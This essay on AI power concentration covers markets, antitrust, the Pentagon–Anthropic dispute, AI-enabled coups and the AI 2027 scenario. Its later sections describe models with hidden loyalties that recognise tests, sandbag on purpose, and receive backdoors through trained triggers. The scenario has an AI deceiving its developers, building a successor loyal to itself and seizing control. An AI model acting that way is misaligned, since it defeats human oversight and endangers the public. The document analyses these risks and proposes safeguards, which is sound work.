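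*Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) treats a consolidated market as one of four possibilities, depending on whether models become interchangeable and whether entry stays expensive. If both happen, AI resembles crude oil, a standard product that only very large companies can afford to supply. If entry stays expensive but models remain distinct, the big technology companies dominate. The late-2026 market has features of both, since entry is very expensive but the models are similar enough for customers to switch between them.

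### The leading companies in late 2026

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an index of AI ability. These were the best scores of the three leading developers in autumn 2026:

| Date | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 October | 58 | 57 | 50 |
| 28 October | 58 | 57 | 59 |
| 18 November | 65 | 62 | 61 |

Google moved from third place to first in a day, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). Within three weeks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had taken the lead, and Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra just behind it. Google then released Gemini 4 Neon, its fourth model in seven weeks. Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) ranked it third.

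Even the order of the leading models is uncertain. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 tasks from fields such as chip design, law and biology, although it did badly at software engineering. In October, five developers, including Meta and Moonshot, each had a model that led at least one of the nine tests in Artificial Analysis' index.

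The companies' finances are much less even. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was $50 billion at the end of November, about the same as two months earlier. Its operating loss in the previous quarter was $13.5 billion, more than the $12.5 billion of revenue it would take in each quarter at that rate. It was also struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round, while Anthropic had just raised $81 billion by selling shares to the public.

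OpenAI is a good test of whether a company can nearly match its rivals on capability and still drop out. A shortage of money for the next few models could force it out, whereas a three-point gap on an index normally would not. Its investors may still provide the money, and two months of flat revenue after 50% growth in a single quarter is a short record to judge from.

*Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes judging these markets by several indicators, including innovation, how often companies change rank, how easily customers switch and who has access to essential inputs. On the first three, the AI market looks highly competitive. Access to chips, data centres and money is far more concentrated and will probably have more influence on how many companies remain in five years.

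### What antitrust law can do

Antitrust authorities are focusing on the companies that supply AI developers. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department is looking into Nvidia's $12.93 billion deal to buy Hugging Face, where many developers distribute open-weight models. The concern is that Nvidia could tie those developers to its own chips and software. Nvidia has promised to keep the platform open to other chip makers. American regulators are also reportedly investigating Arm, which licenses processor designs to other companies and has begun to compete with them in data-centre chips.

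The European Union would not normally review the Hugging Face deal. It usually reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million of sales in the EU, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. A start-up can be important long before it has large sales, so this threshold could miss the most important mergers.

American law generally allows a company to win a market by building better models, and blocking mergers does not prevent this. Korinek and Vipra suggested requiring companies to share data or research, and to offer all customers the same terms. Such rules would slow the growth of a leading company's advantage, but sharing research on powerful models could also give more people access to dangerous capabilities.

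Antitrust law can also hinder cooperation on safety. In 2026, AI companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption so they could slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging" (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*), and Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called it a ruse. A joint slowdown might well protect the existing leaders from newcomers, but it might also stop any one of them from getting far ahead of the others, which is the greater danger if AI is speeding up AI research.

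### Chips, models and final products

A monopoly in chips would give its owner power over who can train and run AI. In early 2024, one estimate put Nvidia's share of the market for data-centre graphics processors at 98%, though this excluded other AI chips, such as those Google makes for itself. A chip monopolist can deprive a lab of computing power, but it needs its own capable model to benefit directly from advanced AI.

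A monopoly in models would be easier to lose. Rivals can copy some of a model's abilities or catch up with their own research, and the monopolist may depend on another company's data centres. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider while it was also developing competing models, and Korinek and Vipra warned that Microsoft could use this position to strangle OpenAI.

AI could spread a company's power into the rest of the economy through final products. Ramzanali and Wheeler (2026) argue in *To Unleash AI Innovation, Stop Model Providers from Picking the Winners* that control of the infrastructure will decide whether a few large companies or many entrepreneurs build the applications. A model developer could keep its best model for its own legal, medical or software business and sell competitors a worse one, which would let it take over other industries one at a time.

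One company with a monopoly at all three levels would be far harder to challenge than three companies with a monopoly at one level each, because each of the three would need the other two. Google comes closest to having a strong position at every level, with its own chips, data centres, models and widely used products, but it does not have a monopoly in AI at any level.

### From monopoly to political control

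A company that controls a market is not necessarily a singleton, which can prevent any challenge to its supremacy, including from governments. Standard Oil once refined about 90% of American oil, but the Supreme Court still broke it up in 1911. Nvidia dominates the market for AI chips, and the American government decides which countries it may sell its best ones to.

Korinek and Vipra expect market concentration in human-level AI to bring an "unprecedented accumulation of power". If AI could do all work, they point out, the market for AI would be the whole economy. A monopolist would then have enormous wealth and political influence, but a government could still tax the wealth or send police to the data centres. To become a singleton, the company would need to get through several further stages:

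1. Its government comes to depend on its AI for defence and administration, and has no substitute.
2. The company keeps control of the copies that the government uses, so that it can withdraw or alter them.
3. It can resist force, perhaps because AI systems loyal to the company run the weapons or the police.
4. It overcomes every other government, including those with their own AI companies.
5. Its owners, managers and AI systems stay united enough to keep control.

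A monopoly helps most with the first stage. The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons is a small example. According to Segal's *The AI Balance of Power*, the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk even as Claude was supporting American operations in Iran. The government could eventually replace Claude if it had several good suppliers, but with only one it would have to give in, do without or take over the company.

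Weaker countries would be vulnerable to AI companies much earlier. Segal notes that these companies could cut them off from models or computing power in a dispute over tax or regulation. A company might therefore dominate dozens of small states while remaining subject to its home government.

The East India Company is probably the closest historical case of a trading monopoly that became a government. It ruled much of India and had an army of about 260,000 men in the early nineteenth century. It won its territory largely by fighting and by exploiting divisions among Indian rulers, and its trading monopoly alone could not have achieved this. The British Parliament still ended its rule in 1858. An AI company might be harder to remove if its workforce and security forces consisted of AIs that obeyed only its managers, but it would then have to control force as well as a market.

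A company could also gain control less openly, by influencing politicians until the government did what the company wanted. The state would keep its formal powers but never use them against the company. One actor could then effectively control a country, but not the world, as long as other countries had independent governments and enough AI to resist.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends spreading data centres and essential parts of the chip industry across democratic countries, and keeping frontier AI available to many parties. These measures would not prevent one company from winning most of the customers, but a government with its own data centres and a second supplier could refuse that company's demands.

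## Governments that seize AI labs and groups that seize governments

An AI lab is subject to the government of the country it operates in, however strong its technology or market position. That government can give the lab orders, merge it with its rivals or take it over. A small group could gain the same power by taking control of the government or of the AI that the government relies on. In both cases, authority over the labs concentrates control, so it matters much less whether one lab or many had been making the progress.

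### What the American government can do to a lab

The main legal tool in the United States is the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept defence contracts and fulfil them before other orders. In March 2020 President Trump used it to order General Motors to make ventilators. The act also lets the government demand information, and in October 2023 President Biden used that power to require developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the requirement in January 2025.

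The Defense Production Act does not let the president take over a lab. It originally included a power to requisition property, but Congress let that lapse in 1953. It is also unclear whether the president could use the remaining powers to make a lab change its product, for example by retraining a model to follow instructions it refuses. The power to prioritise orders is better suited to chips and data centres. The government could tell cloud companies to serve one favoured project first, and other labs that rent their computing power would soon fall behind.

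Nationalising a lab would almost certainly need an act of Congress. In April 1952 President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills to prevent a wartime strike, and the Supreme Court ruled two months later that he had no authority to do so. With Congress's support, the government ran the railways from the end of 1917 until 1920, and a 1946 law gave it a monopoly on making the material for atomic bombs. The Constitution requires the government to compensate the owners of anything it takes, so taking over the leading labs would be extremely expensive.

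A government can get much of the same control by contract. DuPont built and ran the Manhattan Project's main plutonium plant for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. The US government could leave the labs in private hands but become their largest customer, buy shares in them and decide which of their staff get security clearances. It took a stake of about 10% in the chip maker Intel in August 2025.

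In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of mental work. Its specific proposals were more modest than the name suggests: long-term contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the highest priority rating under the Defense Production Act for the things they need. The labs would all depend on the government as a customer but would remain separate.

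### The dispute between the Defense Department and Anthropic

In 2026 the American government tried to force Anthropic, a leading AI lab, to change its terms. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) sets out the undisputed facts. The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The company's terms always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The department nevertheless gave Anthropic a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

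That autumn the department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those two, saying Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law was not written for the surveillance that AI makes possible.

On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would designate it a supply chain risk and cut it off from the department, the department's partners and other agencies. He warned that the department might instead use the Defense Production Act to declare the company essential to national security and compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

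Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, shortly before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's technology, with a six-month transition for agencies such as the Defense Department. Hegseth then announced the designation and declared that no company doing business with the military could do business with Anthropic. He did not use the Defense Production Act, as he had threatened to do.

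### Two courts and two rulings

Hegseth based the designation on two laws, as A&O Shearman's *DoW and Anthropic showdown continues* explains, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts. The position in late November 2026 was as follows:

| | Section 3252 of Title 10 | Section 4713 of Title 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
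| Ruling | Unlawful (27 August) | Lawful, by two votes to one (25 September) |
| Designation | Struck down | In force |
| Next step | None reported | Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case |

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it, and had given the company no chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the definition in Section 3252, which concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a military system. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo written after Trump and Hegseth had announced their decisions.

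Lin also doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, a day after Hegseth formally designated Anthropic, the official who had written the memo emailed Amodei about a new contract and said "we are very close here". By April the government was discussing how to work with Anthropic on its Mythos model. Lin added that the threat to use the Defense Production Act implied that Anthropic was essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with treating it as a danger.

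Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that Lin also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. The government had by then retreated from the order. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, the government's lawyers told the court that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the department.

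The appeals court in Washington was more deferential from the start. In April it refused to suspend the designation while it heard the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the court weighed a limited financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets vital AI during a war. In September the majority held that the department could reasonably exclude Anthropic. Judge Gregory Katsas cited the danger that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down unexpectedly and cause a military operation to fail.

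Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, similarly argues that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling when Congress's own words point to different threats. Thayer (2026) disagrees in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, arguing that a supplier the military depends on creates uncertainty if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology.

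The courts could uphold one designation and strike down the other because the laws differ, but they also disagree about whether the government retaliated. Anthropic asked for the rehearing on 13 October. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to grant the request, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Until then the department can keep Anthropic out of its procurement, though Lin's ruling prevents the much wider boycott that Trump and Hegseth announced.

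### Who controlled the model

The government never took control of Anthropic and didn't need to. At the February meeting, Hegseth said the department had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as theatre. Competition between labs kept Anthropic from having a veto over the military, but it also left Anthropic unable to impose limits by itself.

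Anthropic also could not have enforced its limits, which existed only in the contract. The company could not see what the department asked Claude, and it could not alter or shut down copies already in use. A company that wanted to rule through its government's dependence on its AI would need these powers. Anthropic's main influence was over future models, since a deployed copy of Claude does not update itself and the department would eventually want a better one.

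Restrictions that a developer trains into a model, by contrast, stay with the model wherever it is used. Katsas's worry about models shutting down applies mainly to these. The department's memo also warned that Claude could contain hidden biases or backdoors, although the government later conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque. That concession helped Anthropic in court, but it also means that the government cannot rule out hidden behaviour in any developer's model.

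Anthropic told the courts that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. The company survived easily and sold shares to the public in November, but a lab that depended more on government contracts might have given in. In its rehearing petition, Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. If other labs conclude the same, the government can get similar terms from all of them without owning any.

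### One national project or several

A government could go further and merge the leading labs. *Should there be just one western AGI project?* (Hadshar and Davidson, 2024) examines whether this would be a good idea for the United States and its allies.

Security is one of the main arguments for merging AI labs into a single project, because a thief who has several labs to choose from needs to break into only one. If four labs each have a 10% chance of losing their best model in a given year, and the risks are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 34%. A single project with the same security would have a 10% chance. But it would be a more attractive target, and a government could help several labs improve their security without merging them. A theft from the second-best lab is also less serious than a theft from the best.

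A single project would also end the race between Western labs, which might make it easier to slow down for safety. The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Hadshar and Davidson note that if pooling resources made the United States faster, a larger lead might reduce the pressure to race. But it might also prompt China to speed up. A rival considering sabotage would find one huge project easier to locate and more alarming.

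Pooling computing power would give a large but one-time gain in speed. If three equally rich labs merged, they could spend three times as much on a training run as any one of them alone. Korinek and Vipra's figures suggest that training costs were tripling every year, so the merged project could afford each new size of model about a year earlier. A year is longer than most estimates of China's lag in 2026. But the merger would take time, a government project would probably be more bureaucratic, and a single team would try fewer ideas.

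The most important objection to a single project is that it would concentrate power by combining the best AI with the government's control over the army and police. Dissatisfied researchers would have no rival lab to join, and nobody outside would have equally good AI to check what the project had built. Hadshar and Davidson think it is very unclear whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but tentatively guess that this risk makes it bad. They would rather people worked on improving whichever arrangement comes about than campaigned for a single project.

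That conclusion is sensible as long as several labs can reach an acceptable standard of security. If no one but a government could protect a model well enough, the choice would be between a dangerous concentration of power at home and letting every capable spy service steal the model. Merging the labs by government order would also create a local lead overnight, even if they had been exactly level, because one project would then have all of their researchers, chips and ideas.

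An international project is another possibility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) favours one that has a monopoly on developing AGI but is designed to make it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. Countries outside the project would share enough of the benefits to have little reason to steal the models or race to build their own. The project could fail, as the Baruch Plan did, if the main powers cannot agree on who gives up what first.

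### How a few people could do without supporters

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI could let a handful of people, or even one person, illegally seize control of an established democracy. The most likely plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI labs. The argument concerns AI that surpasses the best human experts at tasks such as designing weapons, planning strategy and hacking.

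Rulers have always needed soldiers to obey, officials to carry out decisions and workers to keep the economy running. Any of these people can refuse or warn others. Suppose everyone who has to know about a plot has an independent 2% chance of exposing it. A plot that needs 200 people then has less than a 2% chance of staying secret, while one that needs five has about a 90% chance. These figures are only illustrative, but a plotter who replaced people with obedient machines could have a much better chance of keeping the plot secret.

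**A workforce loyal to one leader** removes the need to persuade soldiers and officials, and it can enable a coup even if nobody designed it to. In one of the paper's scenarios, an army replaces soldiers with robots during a crisis and trains them to follow both the law and the head of state. The army never specifies which takes priority when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots obey an illegal order. After taking power, the leader could also use the loyal workforce to replace striking workers and the allies who helped with the coup.

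**Hidden loyalties** get around the institutions that would object to such a workforce. An AI would appear to serve the army or the government but would secretly advance one person's interests. The head of a lab could instruct AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into their successors. These models could eventually end up in military systems. The army would test them, but they might recognise the tests and behave well until they were ordered to act.

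Simple hidden behaviours can already be trained into a model. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 but insert weaknesses when told it was 2024, and standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This was a crude example, and Forethought judged in 2025 that it would be very difficult to put a hidden loyalty into a major model without anyone at the lab noticing, because people would have to do a lot of technical work.

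AI is taking over more of that work. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. If the share keeps growing, fewer people will be in a position to notice if someone tampers with a model, though this isn't evidence that anyone has.

Exclusive access to the best AI would leave rivals unable to keep its holders in check. If everyone had similar AI, the government, the opposition, the courts and other companies could use it to watch one another and defend themselves. But a few people with far better AI could out-plan and out-hack all of them. If AI becomes as efficient as the human brain, a lab might run one to ten billion copies of a model as skilled as a human by 2030, and each copy could work about five times as many hours as a person.

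Labs already use new models internally months before releasing them, and they may never release hacking or weapons abilities to the public. The paper also predicted that the number of leading labs would shrink, which had not happened by autumn 2026. But access can still become concentrated inside each lab, where executives might demand versions without safeguards or monitoring, and automation reduces the number of researchers who need access.

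The three dangers make one another worse. Someone with exclusive access to excellent AI can more easily hide a loyalty from auditors, whose own AI is weaker. A model with a hidden loyalty can also do badly on purpose for other users, which gives its secret master exclusive access to its real abilities. In the paper's fictional Project Prometheus, the American government merges the labs, and the project's director replaces his researchers with AIs that answer only to him. He has them build a hidden loyalty into every later system, including the army's drones and tanks, and eventually uses combat robots to surround the White House.

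### Ways to carry it out

Forethought describes four ways to use military AI in a coup. A leader could order robots with a badly designed chain of command to take part. A plotter could activate a hidden loyalty in the systems or hack them. Or a group could secretly build its own robot army. Only this last method does not require the state to have automated its forces first. A coup would not need the whole army, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when other units did not intervene.

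Secretly building an army seems the least likely route, at least at first, because factories need land, electricity and materials, and somebody would probably notice. Hacking military systems, or giving them hidden loyalties, would use weapons the state already has. Both become much more plausible if one company's models run many different military systems, because the same flaw or loyalty could then affect all of them.

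AI could also help with older ways of seizing power that need no robots. A president could use it to find weaknesses in the constitution, produce propaganda and identify opponents. Chan and colleagues also mention targeted persuasion of important decision-makers. A gradual takeover would be harder to recognise than a military coup, and each step might be legal.

### Safeguards

Most of the safeguards in the paper are meant to restore a check that AI would remove. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, and a robot that refuses one would serve the same purpose. Developers would train their models to follow the law and to refuse to help with coups, hidden loyalties or attempts to get around security. Governments would make sure that no single person could command enough military AI to seize power.

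Independent teams would examine models, their training data and their training code for hidden loyalties. Labs would have to secure their models against their own senior executives as well as outsiders. They would also share their best AI with several independent organisations, so that no small group had sole access to it, and armies would buy AI from more than one supplier. Any national project would need protection against coups from the start, and Forethought recommends avoiding centralisation unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

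The American dispute shows that some of this would be difficult in practice. The paper recommends putting rules against coups into the terms of government contracts and says that one person cannot easily remove terms that technology enforces. Anthropic's terms restricted two of the uses most relevant to a coup, but no technology enforced those terms. When the company insisted on them, the government looked for other suppliers. If the appeals court's ruling stands, the department may also treat a supplier's restrictions as a reason to exclude it, which discourages labs from building stronger restrictions.

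### Objections to the coup argument

Armies may be slow to give robots control over large forces, and generals have good reasons to avoid weapons that somebody else could take over. The paper argues that competition with other countries will nevertheless push them to automate quickly, especially once AI speeds up weapons research. A government at war may accept risks it would reject in peacetime. This is plausible, but the danger then depends heavily on whether armies keep people in charge of the weapons. Two of the three dangers also require AI to be widespread in government or the army.

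Another objection is that AI that refuses orders takes power from elected officials. Hegseth accused Anthropic of wanting a veto over military operations. Somebody has to decide which orders the AI will refuse, and in a constitutional crisis the president, the courts and Congress may disagree about what is legal. If the developer decides alone, it gains some of the power that the safeguard was supposed to keep from any one person. It would be better for legislatures to set the rules in advance and make them public. A reasonable starting point is the duty American soldiers already have to refuse clearly unlawful orders.

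Wider access is also risky, because AI that can help a parliament defend itself against a coup might also help someone build a biological weapon. The proposal is to share the strongest abilities only with several trusted institutions, which reduces this danger but leaves a difficult choice about whom to trust.

A head of state determined to seize power might also remove the safeguards. Forethought accepts this but thinks the safeguards would still help, because some would be hard for one person to remove and many leaders would consider a coup only if they saw a clear opportunity. This seems right for plots that develop gradually, but it is less convincing when a leader already has a loyal legislature and can change the rules legally.

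Finally, a coup could happen even if nobody can make powerful AI reliably loyal. An AI with its own goals might pretend to be loyal, help the plotters take over and then remove them, which would still leave the country under one ruler, the AI.

### From one country to the world

A successful coup in Washington would give its leaders control of the United States, but other governments would still have their own armies, and some would have nuclear weapons. The new rulers might also be weaker abroad than the government they replaced, since allies that supply essential chip-making parts might stop cooperating with a dictatorship. To control the world, they would need a further step, such as outgrowing every other economy or neutralizing their rivals' weapons.

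Forethought thinks this step is possible if AI development moves so fast that the leading country comes to dominate all others. The number of countries near the front therefore matters a great deal. If the United States and China have about equally good AI, a coup in one leaves the other free to resist. But if one is far ahead, whoever seizes its government also gets its lead.

A group that used loyal AI to seize a state would find it easier to keep power permanently, which is one part of world domination. To do so, a government has to survive mutinies, elections and succession disputes. An AI workforce that never changed sides could protect it from most of these, and AIs could keep pursuing a ruler's aims after the ruler died. A coup could therefore make control permanent within one country without extending it to any other.

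Hidden loyalties in AI might spread across borders more easily than a government's control could. If the armies of ten allied countries bought AI from the same developer, one hidden loyalty could give a plotter influence in all ten. This is only a possibility, but it could let the plotter gain control of several states without defeating any of them. Countries that build their own models, or buy from several developers, would be much harder to influence this way.

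### When several labs count as one

Having several labs makes a coup harder because each can examine the others' models and sell the government an alternative, though the labs' independence matters more than their number. Forethought considers the risk significantly higher with a single leading project, but still serious with several.

Five American labs are independent of one another but all subject to the same government. In January 2026 Hegseth instructed his department to include an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. If every lab accepts that clause, having five suppliers restrains the military no more than having one would. Having five labs still provides some protection against a plot by the head of one, since the other four have no reason to help and good reason to expose it.

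Labs can also lose their independence by renting computing power from the same cloud company, having the same investors or using the same AI to write their code. If one lab's coding model had a hidden loyalty and the other labs used it to build their own systems, the loyalty might spread to models that look like competitors.

Lab employees are also a check. When Anthropic sued a department that OpenAI and Google both wanted as a customer, employees of those two companies filed a brief supporting Anthropic in a personal capacity. Former judges and retired military officers supported it too. Such lawsuits and public objections depend on people who know what is happening and can risk disagreeing with their employers, and a lab that had automated most of its work would have far fewer of them.

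Labs in different countries are safer from any one government, though perhaps not as safe as they appear. The Defense Production Act does not apply to a lab in France, but that lab probably trains its models on Nvidia's chips, so the American government could still pressure it with export controls.

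## The AI 2027 and AI 2040 scenarios: control that changes hands

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed scenario about AI between 2025 and 2030. One American company has the best AI for most of the scenario, but one vote determines whether control passes to a government committee or to the AI itself. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence.

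### The leader accelerates

The American company is the fictional OpenBrain. Its American rivals are three to nine months behind. DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, is about six months behind in mid-2026.

OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can do AI research. The authors track this with a progress multiplier, *m*, which compares how fast algorithms improve with AI's help and without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that one week's work achieves what would otherwise take a week and a half. Better algorithms account for only about half of AI progress. The other half comes from computing power, which keeps growing at its normal rate, so roughly

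overall speed-up = (*m* + 1) ÷ 2

The multiplier is 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and 50 in September.

In February 2027, Chinese spies steal Agent-2, OpenBrain's best model. They use an insider's credentials to copy it in pieces from about 25 servers in less than two hours. The United States retaliates with cyberattacks, but these do little damage because China has cut its main AI site off from outside networks.

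The theft gives China the same model but fewer chips. In August 2027, American companies together have 70% of the world's AI computing power, including OpenBrain's 20%, and China has 10%. China's government has devoted almost all of China's share to DeepCent, while the American share is split among competitors. DeepCent still works at only half OpenBrain's pace.

By then DeepCent is two months behind instead of six, but the gap in capability has grown. In 2026, six months at OpenBrain's pace equaled about nine months of ordinary progress in algorithms. In the summer of 2027, OpenBrain's pace rises from 10 to 25 times the ordinary rate, so two months equal 20 to 50 months of ordinary progress.

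OpenBrain's managers are formally in charge throughout this period, though the government adds military and intelligence staff to the company's security team after the theft. In September the managers begin to lose control to Agent-4, a model that is better at AI research than any human. OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of it at about 50 times human thinking speed and relies on it for cybersecurity. Agent-4 has not adopted the goals OpenBrain tried to give it, and it plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4 instead of the company. OpenBrain still leads DeepCent, but it can no longer be sure it controls the AI behind that lead.

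In October someone leaks a memo about these suspicions to the *New York Times*. The government responds by setting up an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which votes on whether to keep using Agent-4.

### One vote and two endings

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, and the Chinese leader, whose AI is now three months behind, offers large concessions in return for a pause. The president refuses because the United States is winning. Agent-5 gains influence through excellent advice, lobbying and small favours, without staging a coup. By mid-2028 it controls OpenBrain's computing power, and officials approve almost everything it recommends. In 2029 it makes a deal with DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, and the two merge into a single successor, Consensus-1, which kills nearly everyone in 2030.

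The slowdown ending begins with a 6–4 vote the other way. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and builds Safer-1, a model whose reasoning people can read. OpenBrain loses its lead because Safer-1 has a multiplier of 20, compared with 70 for Agent-4. By December 2027, OpenBrain and DeepCent are about level.

Meanwhile, in November, the American president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AI projects of five trailing American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The act probably would not allow this without the companies' consent, but in the story their leaders agree in return for a place in the merged project. OpenBrain's share of the world's computing power rises from 20% to 50%, five times China's, and by February 2028 OpenBrain is ahead again. Its AI and DeepCent's also agree to a joint successor, but this time the American AI does what its operators want.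 In 2030 the AIs help overthrow the Chinese government, and countries join a world government that the United States plainly controls.

| Date | Most capable AI | Who is in control |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | OpenBrain's, by six months | OpenBrain's managers |
| February 2027 | OpenBrain's, but China has a copy | The managers, with more government involvement |
| September 2027 | OpenBrain's, by two months | The managers in name, Agent-4 increasingly in practice |
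| Race: November 2027 | OpenBrain's, by three months | The committee in name, Agent-5 increasingly in practice |
| Race: 2029 | Consensus-1 | Consensus-1 |
| Slowdown: December 2027 | OpenBrain's and DeepCent's are level | The committee in America, the government in China |
| Slowdown: July 2028 | OpenBrain's | The committee in America, DeepCent-2 increasingly in China |
| Slowdown: 2030 | The American AI | An American-led world government, or whoever commands its AI |

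The last entry is vague because the scenario leaves open what the committee does with its power over the AIs. By 2028 the committee consists of five to ten executives and five to ten officials, including the president. It could hand that power to Congress, perhaps after a member who favours democracy exposes a plot, or keep it permanently. Both outcomes are unipolar, but the first is close to a democracy and the second is a dictatorship by a small group.

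### How two AIs could become one

In both endings, a world with two powers comes under one controller without either power defeating the other. The AIs first agree how to divide what they want. Together they design Consensus-1, an AI whose overriding aim is to carry out the agreement, whatever anyone later orders. They then design chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries replace their old chips at the same rate under inspection. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight 30% of its own infrastructure as well as all of its opponent's. Wei Dai, a computer scientist, suggested in 2019 that AIs might coordinate more easily than people by merging.

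In a standard model of war, the two AIs have a reason to bargain because fighting would destroy some of what they are fighting over. Suppose one AI would win a war with probability *p*, and the war would destroy a fraction *c* of the resources. If each AI values resources in proportion to their amount, the first should accept any share above *p*(1 − *c*) and the second any share above (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). If *p* is 70% and *c* is 20%, the first AI needs at least 56% and the second at least 24%, which leaves 20% to bargain over. In the slowdown ending, the American AI is the stronger of the two and gets most of the resources in space.

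Human states could also do better by bargaining than by fighting, yet they still go to war. James Fearon argued in 1995 that this is mainly because they misjudge or bluff about their strength, and because they can't trust each other to keep a bargain once the balance of power shifts. A joint successor addresses the trust problem, but the AIs could still disagree about who would win a war.

The merger also requires each AI to be able to build a successor with exactly the goals they agreed on. AI 2027 acknowledges that this is impossible today but predicts it will be easy once developers can make a superintelligence follow a written specification, because a treaty is also a written specification.

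Each AI must also be able to check the joint design, which is harder if one is smarter than the other. In the race ending, Agent-4 fools its developers about the goals of the successor it is building. An AI that is months behind its partner could be fooled in the same way, and if it knows this, it may refuse to merge.

The AIs' goals must be clear enough to write down, and what they want must be easy to divide. DeepCent-2 is an unusually easy partner because it mostly wants resources and cares little what happens on Earth. Two AIs that each wanted to prevent what the other wanted would have less to trade. Agent-4 has conflicting drives, and when it designs Agent-5 it puts off deciding which of them it really wants.

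People must also agree to replace the chips. The AIs secure this agreement with a decoy treaty that appears to give both countries what they want. In the slowdown ending, the American AI tells the White House the truth, but the Chinese government cannot check it. According to a footnote, China would not trust American lie detectors, and its own AI might have sabotaged the Chinese ones.

Bargaining gets harder with more than two AIs. *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026) changes the story so that OpenBrain has two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. If any two of three equally strong AIs can exclude the third, no division is stable. If two of them agree to take half each, the third can offer one of them 60%, and the one left out can then make a better offer.

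A merger therefore seems possible but far from inevitable. AIs that can inspect each other so thoroughly might be able to keep an ordinary treaty instead, and each could still defend itself if the other cheated.

### What the authors argue for, and what they have revised

*AI 2027* is a forecast, and its authors endorse neither ending. They defend their claims about growth most carefully, including when AI will match the best human programmers and how quickly research will speed up after that. They published separate forecasts on these points and also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. The date of the theft, the 6–4 votes and the treaty chips illustrate what could happen.

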